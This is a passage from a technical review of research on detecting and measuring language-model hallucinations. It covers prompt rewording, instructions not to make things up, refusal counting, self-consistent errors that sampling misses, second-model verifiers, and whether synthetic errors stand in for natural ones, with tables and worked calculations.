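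Some rewordings may also have changed the meaning of the questions. A language model checked whether each rewording was equivalent to the original, and Liang and colleagues compared its decisions with those of two people. Of the rewordings the model accepted, one person agreed with 77% and the other with 68%. Liang and colleagues report almost no changes of meaning in the final prompts, but they measured this with the same language model that had filtered them. Some of the apparent hallucinations may therefore be reasonable answers to a slightly different question.

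The search tries many versions of a question and keeps the worst, so even with a perfect check, it can show only that an equivalent question with a higher error rate exists, not how often users ask it. HaluEval-Wild is better evidence of what users ask because it uses their own queries, although Zhu and colleagues also kept only the difficult ones.

Simhi and colleagues didn't search for the worst wording, so their prompts are less open to this objection. They also offer two pieces of evidence that the prompts are realistic. Similar requests for help appear in logs of real conversations, and four annotators gave the prompts an average rating of 2.56 on a scale from 1 (very neutral) to 5 (very leading), compared with 3.60 for prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. But 2.56 is still some way from very neutral, and the full set of 56 realistic prompts includes the Alice-Bob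 story. Simhi and colleagues call the use of induced errors a "main limitation", because natural errors may have other triggers and properties.

### Telling a model not to make things up

Some prompts might reduce errors, but simply asking for honesty isn't enough to prevent them. Kalai and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to give a birthday only if it knew it, and it invented three dates. The truthful condition in *HACK* also didn't prevent errors on questions whose answers the model knew, though that experiment couldn't detect any errors that the instructions corrected.

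Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested a stricter instruction on long texts. They shortened novels by Balzac to various lengths and inserted invented facts about the characters, so even a model that had memorised Balzac would have to find these facts in the text. Of the 30 questions in each quiz, some asked for a fact stated in the text (extraction), some required an inference from the facts, and others tested whether the model would admit that the text didn't contain the answer. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call the score on this last group faithfulness.

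The standard prompt told the model to infer the most logical answer if the text didn't state one explicitly. The other prompt kept this rule and told the model to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was neither explicit nor implied. It also prohibited assumptions or inferences beyond the text and ended with "Don't make it up."

Each model took 100 quizzes with each prompt, covering ten text lengths and ten positions for the facts. The table shows the percentage of correct responses, with the standard prompt first and the stricter prompt second.

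| Model | Extraction | Inference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 98.4 → 98.0 | 98.5 → 98.9 | 86.5 → 87.0 |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 96.4 → 90.3 | 95.8 → 92.1 | 74.1 → 89.8 |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 78.7 → 78.8 | 58.5 → 58.0 | 83.2 → 82.4 |
| Deepseek-v3.2-chat | 99.4 → 98.7 | 93.6 → 94.0 | 86.7 → 91.2 |

With the stricter prompt, ChatGPT-5-mini invented far fewer answers but also missed more facts that were in the text. At the longest text length it could accept, its extraction score fell from 89% to 72% and its inference score from 88% to 68%. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this loss a "safety tax". Of the four models, only ChatGPT-5-mini had a large loss. Deepseek became more faithful with almost no loss, while Gemini and Claude barely changed.

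We also can't tell from this experiment which part of the instruction made the difference. The standard prompt asks for the most logical answer and doesn't mention that the model may decline, so the model is partly following instructions when it invents an answer. The stricter prompt both allows the model to decline and forbids invention. A third prompt that offered the "Not mentioned" answer without forbidding invention would separate the two effects. It might keep most of the benefit without making the model so reluctant to answer.

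### Counting refusals separately

A model that refused every question would have a faithfulness score of 100%. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this problem "faithfulness masking", and one of their additional tests produced a result close to it. They scattered ten facts through the longest text that ChatGPT-5-mini could accept, with most of them near the middle. Under the stricter prompt, its extraction and inference scores both fell from 60% to 0%, while its faithfulness score rose from 80% to 100%. They ran only one quiz with each prompt, so the exact numbers mean little, but judged by the faithfulness score alone, the instruction would have seemed to work perfectly.

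The same thing can happen less obviously. Suppose we ask a model 100 answerable questions, first with an ordinary prompt and then with an instruction not to guess. The last row shows what we would expect if the model instead refused the same number of questions at random.

| Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70 | 25 | 5 | 26% |
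| With the instruction | 60 | 12 | 28 | 17% |
| Random refusals | 53 | 19 | 28 | 26% |

The instruction cuts the hallucination rate from 25% to 12%, but the model also gives ten fewer correct answers. If the answers otherwise stayed the same, 13 of the 23 new refusals replaced errors and ten replaced correct answers. Refusing 23 questions at random would also reduce the number of errors, from 25 to 19, but the share of wrong answers among attempts would stay at 26% and the model would be no better at recognising what it doesn't know.

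Every test of such an instruction should therefore report the number of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. Readers can calculate everything else in the table from these counts. A hallucination rate alone doesn't show whether the model answered more questions correctly or just answered fewer.

Published error rates are hard to compare partly because researchers treat refusals differently. Rykov and colleagues removed them from PsiloQA. Zhu and colleagues counted a response as free of hallucination if the model admitted it couldn't answer. Simhi and colleagues initially counted any answer that didn't match the reference as an error, which would include a refusal. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili scored both refusals and wrong answers as 0 on questions with an answer in the text.

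This also affects how we should interpret other instructions that seem to help. Zhu and colleagues found that the hallucination rate generally fell when they asked models to review their answers and correct any hallucinations, and fell further when they told the model what type of hallucination to look for. Some of the improvement may be real correction, but some may come from models withdrawing answers without replacing them, which would lower the hallucination rate by the same amount.

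The three counts should also be separate for questions that the source answers and questions that it doesn't, because a refusal is a failure on the first and correct on the second. Whether an instruction is worth using can depend on the proportion of each that a user asks. Averaged over all text lengths, the stricter prompt led ChatGPT-5-mini to give 6.1 fewer correct answers per 100 extraction questions and 15.7 fewer invented answers per 100 questions without an answer. If losing a correct answer is as harmful as receiving an invented one, the instruction is worth using when more than 28% of a user's questions have no answer in the text (6.1 / (6.1 + 15.7)). At the longest text, both reductions are 17 per 100, so the threshold rises to 50%. The threshold is lower for someone who would rather miss a fact than receive a false one.

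## Errors that every sample repeats, and the case for outside evidence

Resampling and rewording can expose an error only if the answers change. When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, both methods miss the error, and each repetition makes it look more trustworthy.

Developers of sampling methods accept that the methods miss errors repeated in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues excluded such errors from what semantic entropy is supposed to detect. Researchers disagree about how common these errors are. Sampling methods wrongly treat them as reliable, which matters little if they are one error in fifty but much more if they are half of all errors.

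Sceptics also argue, more worryingly, that as models improve, they may stop making the errors that vary between samples but keep making the ones that every sample repeats. Sampling would then become less useful with each new generation of models.

### Counting the errors that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested this argument. They had a model answer each question at temperature 0 and used Llama-3.1-70B to judge whether the answer matched the reference. If it was wrong, they drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5 and compared all 16 with an entailment classifier. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and inconsistent otherwise.

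They counted both kinds of error on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. The nine models were five versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four versions of Llama 3 with 1 to 70 billion. The number of inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models got larger, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. The larger models therefore made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors was self-consistent.

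To compare detectors fairly, Tan and colleagues built one test set with only inconsistent errors and another with only self-consistent ones, each with the same number of errors and correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
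| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Hidden-state probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Hidden-state probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across four models and both question sets, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. A probe trained on the same question set scored between 0.75 and 0.86, so the model's activations often contain some sign of an error that its answers don't show. But the probe is trained on answers already marked right or wrong, and those marks are a form of outside evidence.

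### Why 0.46 was almost inevitable

Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors because their samples didn't vary, so a detector that measures variation could hardly have done better than chance. If all these errors and 92% of the correct answers had an entropy of 0, the AUROC would be 0.46, because ties count as half and the other correct answers would look more suspicious than the errors. The selection also helps explain the 0.88, because the samples for every inconsistent error varied at least once.

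A realistic test set contains both kinds. AUROC is an average over the errors, so if a share s of them is self-consistent and the correct answers are similar, we get

AUROC = 0.46s + 0.88(1 − s).

This is 0.84 if 10% of errors are self-consistent, 0.80 if 20% are, and 0.67 if 50% are. Farquhar and colleagues' average of 0.79 would correspond to about 20%. That is only a rough guess, because their models, questions and temperature were different.

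The formula also shows how a detector's score can fall because the model has improved. If a small model makes 40 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors per 100 questions, and a large model makes 10 of each, the AUROC falls from 0.80 for the small model to 0.67 for the large one. Yet the large model gives only 20 wrong answers instead of 50, and sampling misses no more errors than it does with the small model.

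### What more samples and higher temperatures can recover

Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends partly on luck. An answer with a probability of 0.95 appears in all 15 samples 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵), compared with 86% for a probability of 0.99 and less than 4% for 0.80. The category therefore includes both errors that the model almost always repeats and errors that a few more samples might have exposed.

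The temperature matters even more. If an answer is a single token with only one alternative, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises its probability from 81% to 95%. At temperature 1, which Farquhar and colleagues used, that answer would appear in all 15 samples less than 5% of the time. Some of Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors would probably have varied under those conditions.

Drawing more samples also narrows the uncertainty. Fifteen identical answers are still compatible with an 18% chance of a different answer on the next draw, since 0.82¹⁵ is about 5%. After 100 identical answers, the highest chance compatible at the same 5% threshold is about 3%.

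Raising the temperature or drawing more samples doesn't help if the model gives a false answer as high a probability as it gives correct ones. Suppose a wrong answer to one question and a correct answer to another each have a probability of 99.9% and a single alternative. Sampling can't distinguish them at any temperature or with any number of samples. Extra sampling can detect only errors that are less probable than most correct answers. This may be why higher temperatures didn't consistently improve the AUROC in *From Tokens to Semantics*.

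### Errors that survive a change of prompt

Changing the prompt could expose an error that resampling misses, so the case for outside evidence is stronger if errors persist when the prompt changes too. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, asked 16 models multiple-choice questions in several formats, for example with different instructions or examples, and recorded how often the chosen option changed.

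Their results for GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model, depended heavily on the questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the model's accuracy was 20%, and it gave the same answer in every format to 77% of the questions. It can have been consistently right on at most 20% of the questions, so it gave the same wrong answer every time on at least 57%, which is at least 71% of its errors.

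On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, its accuracy was 29% and its answer changed on 52% of the questions. By the same calculation, at least 26% of its errors were the same in every format. The true share could be higher, but the two sets clearly produce different kinds of failure, so a single figure for the share of repeated errors would mean little without a description of the questions.

The test behind these figures leaves little room for variation, because the model has to choose from a few options and the software takes the most probable one. The formats also may not have reworded the question itself. Still, the figures show that a misconception can survive many changes to the text around the question.

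Results for larger commercial models are mixed. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) tested several detectors on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On TriviaQA, the best measure of agreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama but only about 0.65 for the other two. Chauhan interprets the drop as a shift towards "entrenched" errors, which the model repeats with high token probabilities. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, the scores instead rose from 0.67 for Llama to 0.77 for GPT-4o and 0.79 for Gemini. Greater capability therefore doesn't make sampling worse on every kind of question.

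*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a result that points in the same direction as the TriviaQA scores, though it uses "consistency" to mean applying a concept in the same way across related prompts. In its medical case study, models that were more consistent in this sense were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had validated, even after controlling for benchmark performance.

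### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A confident error doesn't always come from a false belief. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for errors on questions that a model had already answered correctly several times. They asked these questions again with either a child's request for help with a school project or the story about Alice and Bob placed before them. They measured the model's certainty by the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy.

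For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated errors from correct answers in a set with equal numbers of each. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were classed as "certain". Simhi and colleagues later reported 9% to 43% in *HACK*, using more ordinary prompts.

Calling some of these errors "certain" overstates the model's certainty. In one test with Mistral-7B, about 20% of errors exceeded the threshold, which was a first-token probability of only 0.5. An answer with a probability of 0.6 would almost never appear in all 15 samples, so many of these aren't self-consistent errors in Tan and colleagues' sense. The percentages are better understood as the share of errors that each measure misses at its best threshold. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, about 20% of errors had a probability of 0.9 or more.

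Many of the confident errors recurred after both introductions, so they weren't just random noise. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the two sets of high-probability errors overlapped by 27% (questions in both sets divided by questions in either). Random subsets of its errors overlapped by less than 4%.

We don't necessarily need outside evidence to catch these errors. The model gave the right answer without the introduction, so removing the introduction and asking again would reveal a conflict, even if resampling the original prompt didn't.

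### How one error leads to the next

A model can also make a false claim to justify a wrong answer it has already given. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models began with Yes or No more than 95% of the time and explained the answer afterwards. After wrongly saying that 9677 wasn't prime, GPT-4 claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677. When asked separately, it correctly said that 13 isn't a factor of 9677.

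Once a model has said that the prime number 9677 isn't prime, the most natural continuation is to name its factors, and any factors it names will be wrong. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. Sampling more randomly, at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9, left the error rates about as high as at temperature 0.

Asking separate questions worked better. ChatGPT recognised 67% of the false claims in its own explanations, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. These rates may overstate the models' ability, because the correct response was always to reject the claim, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Telling the models to think step by step before answering also helped. They made no errors on the senator questions and got at most 10% of the prime number questions wrong. Models that reason before they answer should be less prone to this failure, though an early mistake in the reasoning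 can still lead to others.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the same effect in long answers by checking each claim with a web search. In answers from Qwen3-8B that contained both supported and unsupported claims, 29% of the claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with 50% of those that followed an unsupported one. The ratio of the second rate to the first rose from 1.08 for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 1.71 for Qwen3-8B. Some of the effect may come from difficult parts of a topic, where several claims in a row are likely to be wrong anyway.

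### The part of an error that a model's own probabilities can't show

Chakrabarti argues that later errors in such a sequence are hard for sampling to detect. The argument compares the model's probability for a possible next token x, p_M(x), with that of a stronger model, p_O(x):

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x).

Averaged over tokens drawn from the model, the squared disagreement has two parts:

mean of δ² = (mean of δ)² + variance of δ.

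The mean of δ equals the cross-entropy between the two models minus the first model's entropy. This entropy therefore enters the first part directly but not the second, which Chakrabarti calls risk.

Suppose a model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the stronger model gives the same probabilities, both parts, the squared mean and the variance, are 0. If it gives each token 50%, they are 0.14 and 0.43. The first model's entropy is 0.33 in both cases, so we can't distinguish them by sampling from that model, however many samples we take.

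This equation shows precisely why outside evidence can help. But it holds for any two models, so we can't use it to estimate how many errors sampling misses in practice. Also, an answer can disagree with a stronger model's answer and still be true.

Chakrabarti's measurements give some support to the argument. When a Qwen3 model began its first unsupported claim, both its entropy and the spread of δ jumped. The entropy lost half of its excess within one token, while the spread took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens. But the entropy settled 11% to 45% above its earlier level, and the spread, measured as a standard deviation, settled only 0% to 9% above. Some of the model's uncertainty therefore remained, and the difference in timing lasted only a few tokens.

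Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a sequence. There were nearly four times as many of these follow-on claims as first false claims.

The way Chakrabarti calculated semantic entropy may explain much of this. A classifier compared each claim with 25 fresh answers to the original prompt and sorted them by whether they entailed the claim, contradicted it or did neither. A detail that builds on an earlier invention may not come up in the fresh answers. If 24 answers don't mention it and one contradicts it, the entropy is 0.17, about the average for follow-on errors in the 8-billion-parameter model. The entropy would be the same if 24 answers contradicted the claim and one didn't mention it.

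A low value therefore doesn't show that the model would repeat the error. SelfCheckGPT's prompting version would flag the claim in both cases, because it checks whether the other samples support the claim. Farquhar and colleagues' method for long texts would query the model about the claim directly.

Chakrabarti also compared false claims only with other false claims. To know whether detection gets worse, we would need the entropy of true claims in the same positions, and Chakrabarti doesn't claim to compare the accuracy of named detectors. The semantic entropy result comes from a single-author preprint and covers four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with reasoning mode off. A version of Claude with web search labelled the claims, and no human spot-checked the labels. I would treat the result as a reason to test detectors separately on later claims, not as proof that sampling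 fails on them.

### Using a second model

If a model's own signals are too weak, another model may help. Tan and colleagues give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, called the verifier, and train a probe on the verifier's activations. They then combine its score s_V with the score s_M from a probe on the first model:

score = (1 − λ)s_M + λs_V.

They chose the weight λ on validation data. Averaged over four models and two question sets, this cross-model probe raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86. When the probes were trained on one question set and tested on the other, the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.83.

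Much of the benefit may come from using a better model. For Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the ordinary probe scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter verifier raised this to 0.836 or 0.845, depending on the model family, while Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as verifier, the best λ was 1, so the probe on the first model contributed nothing. The method also needs labelled answers and access to the verifier's activations.

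A second model can help because models often get different questions wrong. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. This low overlap also makes it unlikely that faulty reference answers explain most of the errors Tan and colleagues counted. If many of the answers marked wrong were actually correct, a strong second model should often have given them too.

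The overlap may still understate how often the two models agree on a falsehood, because a case counted only if Llama gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples. An answer with a probability of 0.95 per sample would fail that test more than half the time. The figure also doesn't mean that Llama was right on the other 90.4%.

*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) uses several models without looking at their activations. The method divides a fixed number of samples equally among the models, groups all the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the pool. Like pooling answers to different wordings, this can reveal a disagreement that no single model's samples show.

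Till and colleagues tested teams drawn from 15 models with 6 to 141 billion parameters on 11 sets of questions, with about 40 answers per question. For 586 teams of strong, well-matched models, pooling raised AUROC by an average of 1.8% over the best single model in the team and 5.6% over the median model. These gains are relative, so 1.8% would raise an AUROC of 0.80 to only about 0.81. Pooling beat the best single model in 92% of these teams.

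Pooling also changes the final answer, which is the one most samples give. The team and the single model therefore make different errors, so the AUROC gain doesn't measure how many of a particular model's repeated errors the team would catch. The gains were less reliable with weaker models because they more often disagreed with correct answers. Similarly, SAC3's second model helped on one set of natural errors but not on the other.

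### When models share an error

Two models are likely to share an error if both learned it from the same widely copied text, or if one was trained on the other's output. Models from the same family have more training in common. In Tan and colleagues' tests, a verifier from another family worked better than one of about the same size from the same family. Till and colleagues cite evidence that stronger models tend to fail in more similar ways. But in their own tests, stronger models gained more from pooling, perhaps because they are also more likely to repeat their own errors. Even a few models in a team that share a falsehood can outvote the one model that answers correctly.

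Questions that nobody can answer are a particular problem. On 500 such questions, Chauhan found that agreement among samples was close to useless for GPT-4o and Gemini, with an AUROC of 0.50. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from another company, to judge the answers raised the AUROC only to 0.53. Chauhan suggests identifying such questions in advance and declining to answer them.

### Checking against retrieved evidence

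A reliable document that covers the claim can expose an error that every model makes. In the SelfCheckGPT experiment, replacing the samples with a Wikipedia paragraph helped mainly with major inaccuracies. But that comparison covered all of GPT-3's errors, so we can't tell from it how many repeated errors Wikipedia exposed.

Ganesh and colleagues report that retrieving documents for a model before it answers reduced hallucinations overall but introduced a new source of inconsistency, because a change in the prompt can change which documents the system finds. Checking the answer afterwards could avoid some of this inconsistency by searching for the claim rather than the prompt.

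Outside evidence has gaps too. Mündler and colleagues found contradictions in ChatGPT's text that their annotators couldn't settle by searching online. But when all the samples agree on a false claim, comparing them won't reveal the error, and a document may be the only way to find it.

### Measuring the share in current models

Tan and colleagues' largest model has 72 billion parameters, and newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. To find the share of repeated errors in current models, researchers would need to start with questions people really ask and have annotators check the answers against sources rather than an old answer key.

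For each error, researchers could write five equivalent questions and draw 20 answers to each at temperature 1. They should report how often the original wrong answer recurs, both within a wording and across wordings, instead of dividing errors into two groups at an arbitrary cut-off. They should do the same for a random selection of correct answers. If 30% of errors recur in at least 95 of the 100 answers but almost all correct answers recur in all 100, sampling can still distinguish some of those errors from correct answers. It can't do so if the errors recur just as often as the correct answers.

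Finding enough errors takes the most work. If the true share of repeated errors is about 30%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes roughly 320 errors. For a model that gets 5% of its answers wrong, annotators would have to check about 6,500 answers. Withholding source passages would produce errors much faster, but it might also produce more guesses that vary from sample to sample, which would lower the share of repeated errors.

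## Do induced and synthetic errors resemble natural ones?

Researchers could avoid most of the work of finding natural errors if errors caused by a missing passage or made by editing a text were good substitutes. Papers on such substitutes often merge the question of whether these errors are of the same types as natural ones, in similar proportions, with the question of whether detectors rank in the same order on both.

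A realistic mix of errors is neither necessary nor sufficient for a test set to rank detectors correctly. A set with far too many wrong dates may still rank them correctly if the best detector is best on every type of error. A set with a realistic mix of wrong dates and names may rank them wrongly if the method used to make the errors left traces that only some detectors pick up.

### How far two sets of errors overlap

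Suppose we ask a model 1,000 questions twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt meant to induce errors.

| | Wrong with ordinary prompt | Right with ordinary prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong with inducing prompt | 30 | 130 | 160 |
| Right with inducing prompt | 10 | 830 | 840 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Of the 40 natural errors, 30 (75%) also appear under the inducing prompt, but those 30 make up only 19% of the 160 induced errors. A researcher who collects the induced errors therefore gets most of the natural ones, mixed with more than four times as many errors that don't occur naturally.

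The inducing prompt causes errors on 16% of all questions, so if those errors fell at random, it would recover about 16% of the natural errors. The actual rate, 75%, is far higher. In PsiloQA, where about four in five answers contain an error, a recovery rate of 80% could be due to chance. The other figure, 19%, could be at most 25%, because there are only 40 natural errors.

A model doesn't make the same errors every time it gets the same prompt, so researchers should also run the ordinary prompt again. If only 32 of the 40 errors from the first run recur, an inducing prompt that recovers 30 is doing almost as well as we could expect. Researchers should also compare the wrong answers themselves, because a model that outputs Rome with one prompt and London with the other has made two different errors.

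The closest published figures are probably those in *HACK*, where any two prompt conditions shared 29% to 47% of their combined errors. If the two sets are the same size, 45% to 64% of the errors in one also occur in the other.

These measures don't work for synthetic errors, because an editor decides which answers become wrong. We can compare synthetic errors with natural ones only by error type and detector results.

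### Translation errors from a weakened model

*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita et al., 2023) compared eight detectors on natural and induced errors from the same translation model, NLLB-200. Professional translators marked hallucinations (information unrelated to the source sentence) in 18 translation directions. Dale and colleagues induced more hallucinations by reducing the output of the layers that bring in information from the source sentence to 30% of its normal value. The resulting text was still fluent but depended less on the source. This method changed the model rather than the prompt, though the effect is a little like withholding a passage.

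The table shows how well each detector ranked translations by the severity of their hallucinations, on a scale similar to AUROC. For the matched columns, Dale and colleagues cut both sets to the same number of each type of error from each text source and translation direction.

| Detector | What it measures | Natural | Induced | Natural, matched | Induced, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | the model's probability for its translation | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
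| ALTI | how much the translation depends on the source | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| ALTIᵀ | how much of the source the model used | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Attn-OT | unusual patterns of attention to the source | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| COMET-QE | estimated translation quality | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| LaBSE | similarity of source and translation | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
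| LASER | similarity of source and translation | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| XNLI | entailment in both directions | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

In the full sets, Seq-Logprob ranks first at detecting natural hallucinations but fourth on induced ones, while ALTI rises from fifth to first. Dale and colleagues warn that conclusions drawn from a perturbed model probably won't apply to natural errors, and say this also holds for the matched sets.

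The warning applies mainly to the three detectors that measure the model's use of the source. In the matched sets, they score 0.06 to 0.11 higher on induced errors than on natural ones, probably because Dale and colleagues induced the errors by weakening what these detectors measure. The scores of the four detectors that use only the text differ by at most 0.02.

Matching also makes the two rankings much more alike, raising their rank correlation from 0.65 for the full sets to 0.95 for the matched ones (1 means identical order). Most of the disagreement about hallucinations therefore seems to come from a different mix of errors. These correlations are rough because there are only eight detectors and some of their scores differ by only 0.01. Even with matching, a researcher who used the induced errors to choose between Seq-Logprob and ALTI would make the wrong choice.

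Matching didn't help with omissions, where a translation leaves something out. The rank correlation fell from 0.81 in the full sets to 0.67 in the matched ones. In the matched sets, ALTIᵀ detected natural omissions best, scoring 0.76, but it scored 0.61 on induced ones, where XNLI did best.

Even the natural set doesn't have the mix of errors that users would see. NLLB-200 rarely hallucinates, so Dale and colleagues favoured translations that automatic measures had flagged as suspicious. Those measures included six of the eight detectors in the table.

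### Probes trained on edited text

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained hidden-state probes on natural and synthetic errors. Llama 2 13B summarised news articles, continued conversations using a given fact, and described restaurants from a list of attributes. Annotators marked anything in its responses that the source didn't support. These errors are natural, although CH-Wang and colleagues chose the number of examples in each prompt to get a good balance of supported and unsupported responses.

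The synthetic errors were based on reference responses that the model hadn't written. For news, CH-Wang and colleagues used an existing set of summaries that people had edited to contain errors. For the other two tasks, they changed the source so that it no longer supported the response. The table gives the F1 score for finding responses with an error. The last column gives the score on natural errors for flagging responses at random, at the rate that maximizes F1.

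| Task | Natural → natural | Synthetic → natural | Natural → synthetic | Synthetic → synthetic | Random flags, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Conversations | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Restaurants | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

(The arrows point from the training data to the test data.)

Probes trained on synthetic errors scored 0.09 to 0.19 lower on natural errors than probes trained on natural ones. They did no better than random flags on restaurants and only slightly better on conversations. On news, the score of 0.66 looks like the worst result in its column, but it was 0.23 above random, so training on edited summaries did help detect natural errors there. This probe also had less training data than the one trained on natural errors.

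In the other direction, probes trained on natural errors did almost as well on the synthetic conversation and restaurant examples as probes trained for those tasks. On the edited news summaries, the probe trained on natural errors scored only 0.17, while flagging every summary would have scored 0.67 because half of them contained an error. If at least half of the probe's flags were right, it found only about one in ten of the errors.

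This result undermines the use of synthetic errors even as a minimum standard. That use assumes that a detector that misses a deliberate edit will also miss subtler natural errors. The news probe would have failed the standard, yet on natural errors it outscored every other method in the comparison and an expert annotator.

One possible explanation is that the probe had to work with the model's activations for human-written text. Unfamiliar text can't be the whole explanation, because CH-Wang and colleagues also ran Llama 2 13B's responses through the 7B and 70B versions and found no significant difference in detection. But those models are closely related, and human summaries may be less familiar to all three. The people who labelled the edited summaries also followed different instructions.

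### Why edited answers favour some sampling methods

Neither of these studies tested methods that draw several samples, but we can predict one problem from how they work. A natural error is an answer the model is at least somewhat likely to give, so further samples may repeat it. An edited error is usually one the model wouldn't have made, so further samples will contradict it.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly and would give the same answer to each question every time we sampled it. We edit 50 of the answers to make them false. SelfCheckGPT compares each answer with the samples, which contradict all the edited answers and support all the others, so its AUROC could be 1. Semantic entropy depends only on the samples, so it is 0 for all 100 questions and its AUROC is 0.5.

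On natural errors, both methods rely on the model's tendency to vary its answers when it is wrong, so we expect their scores to be much closer. The edited set makes one method look perfect and the other useless, and it contains no self-consistent errors. This may partly explain why the sampling detector in Chen and colleagues' comparison did much better on synthetic errors than on natural errors.

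Errors induced by withholding a passage may also be too easy for sampling methods to detect. The model may be guessing, so its answers vary between samples. Or, if the further samples are drawn with the passage in the prompt, they may contradict the error. The score wouldn't measure how well the method finds errors that the model makes even with the passage in its prompt.

### Real mistakes in peer reviews

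Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluPeer* that training on synthetic errors helped a detector find genuine ones. They collected reviews of machine-learning papers and had a language model insert false claims into them, following a list of 205 detailed error types. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model, on altered reviews from one conference and tested it on 1,161 unaltered reviews from another. Two experts had already compared those reviews with the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found hallucinations in 20 of them, all of which the detector flagged.

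Its false positive rate was 22.1%. At that rate, 252 of the other 1,141 reviews were false alarms, so only 7% of the flagged reviews contained a genuine error. The next table shows how much the training changed.

| Detector | Genuine errors found (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, prompt only | 19 | 337 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on synthetic errors | 20 | 252 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 14 | 388 |
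| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on synthetic errors | 16 | 264 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompt only | 20 | 376 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompt only | 17 | 3 |

After training on synthetic errors, Qwen3-32B found all 20 genuine errors, up from 19, and raised 85 fewer false alarms. The drop in false alarms is better evidence of transfer than the perfect detection rate, since the training added only one detection and GPT-OSS-120B also found all 20. Twenty errors are also too few to establish near-perfect detection, because a detector that catches 86% of errors would catch all 20 about 5% of the time.

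False alarms seem to be more common on real reviews than on synthetic ones. When Lin and colleagues tested the same kind of detector on altered reviews from the second conference, it had 86% accuracy, 87% precision and 85% recall, which implies a false positive rate of about 13%. Some false alarms on real reviews occur because reviewers quote exaggerated claims from the papers and the detector treats those claims as the reviewers' own.

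People wrote the reviews in this test, so the 20 errors are human mistakes. The result is evidence that errors inserted by a language model can help a detector find errors made by people. It doesn't show that inserted errors help a detector find a language model's natural errors.

Lin and colleagues also looked at whether the synthetic error types match natural ones by checking 200 passages that their detector had flagged in a larger set of real reviews. Of these, 11 were genuine errors. One reviewer wrote that a method minimised a quantity that it actually maximised, and another named the model Phi-3 when the paper had used Phi-2. These cases show that some of the synthetic types occur in real reviews. But the detector was trained on those types, so the check can't measure what share of real errors belongs to other types. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that natural errors may involve more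 complex reasoning failures than single-sentence edits can imitate.

### When the error types differ but the ranking holds

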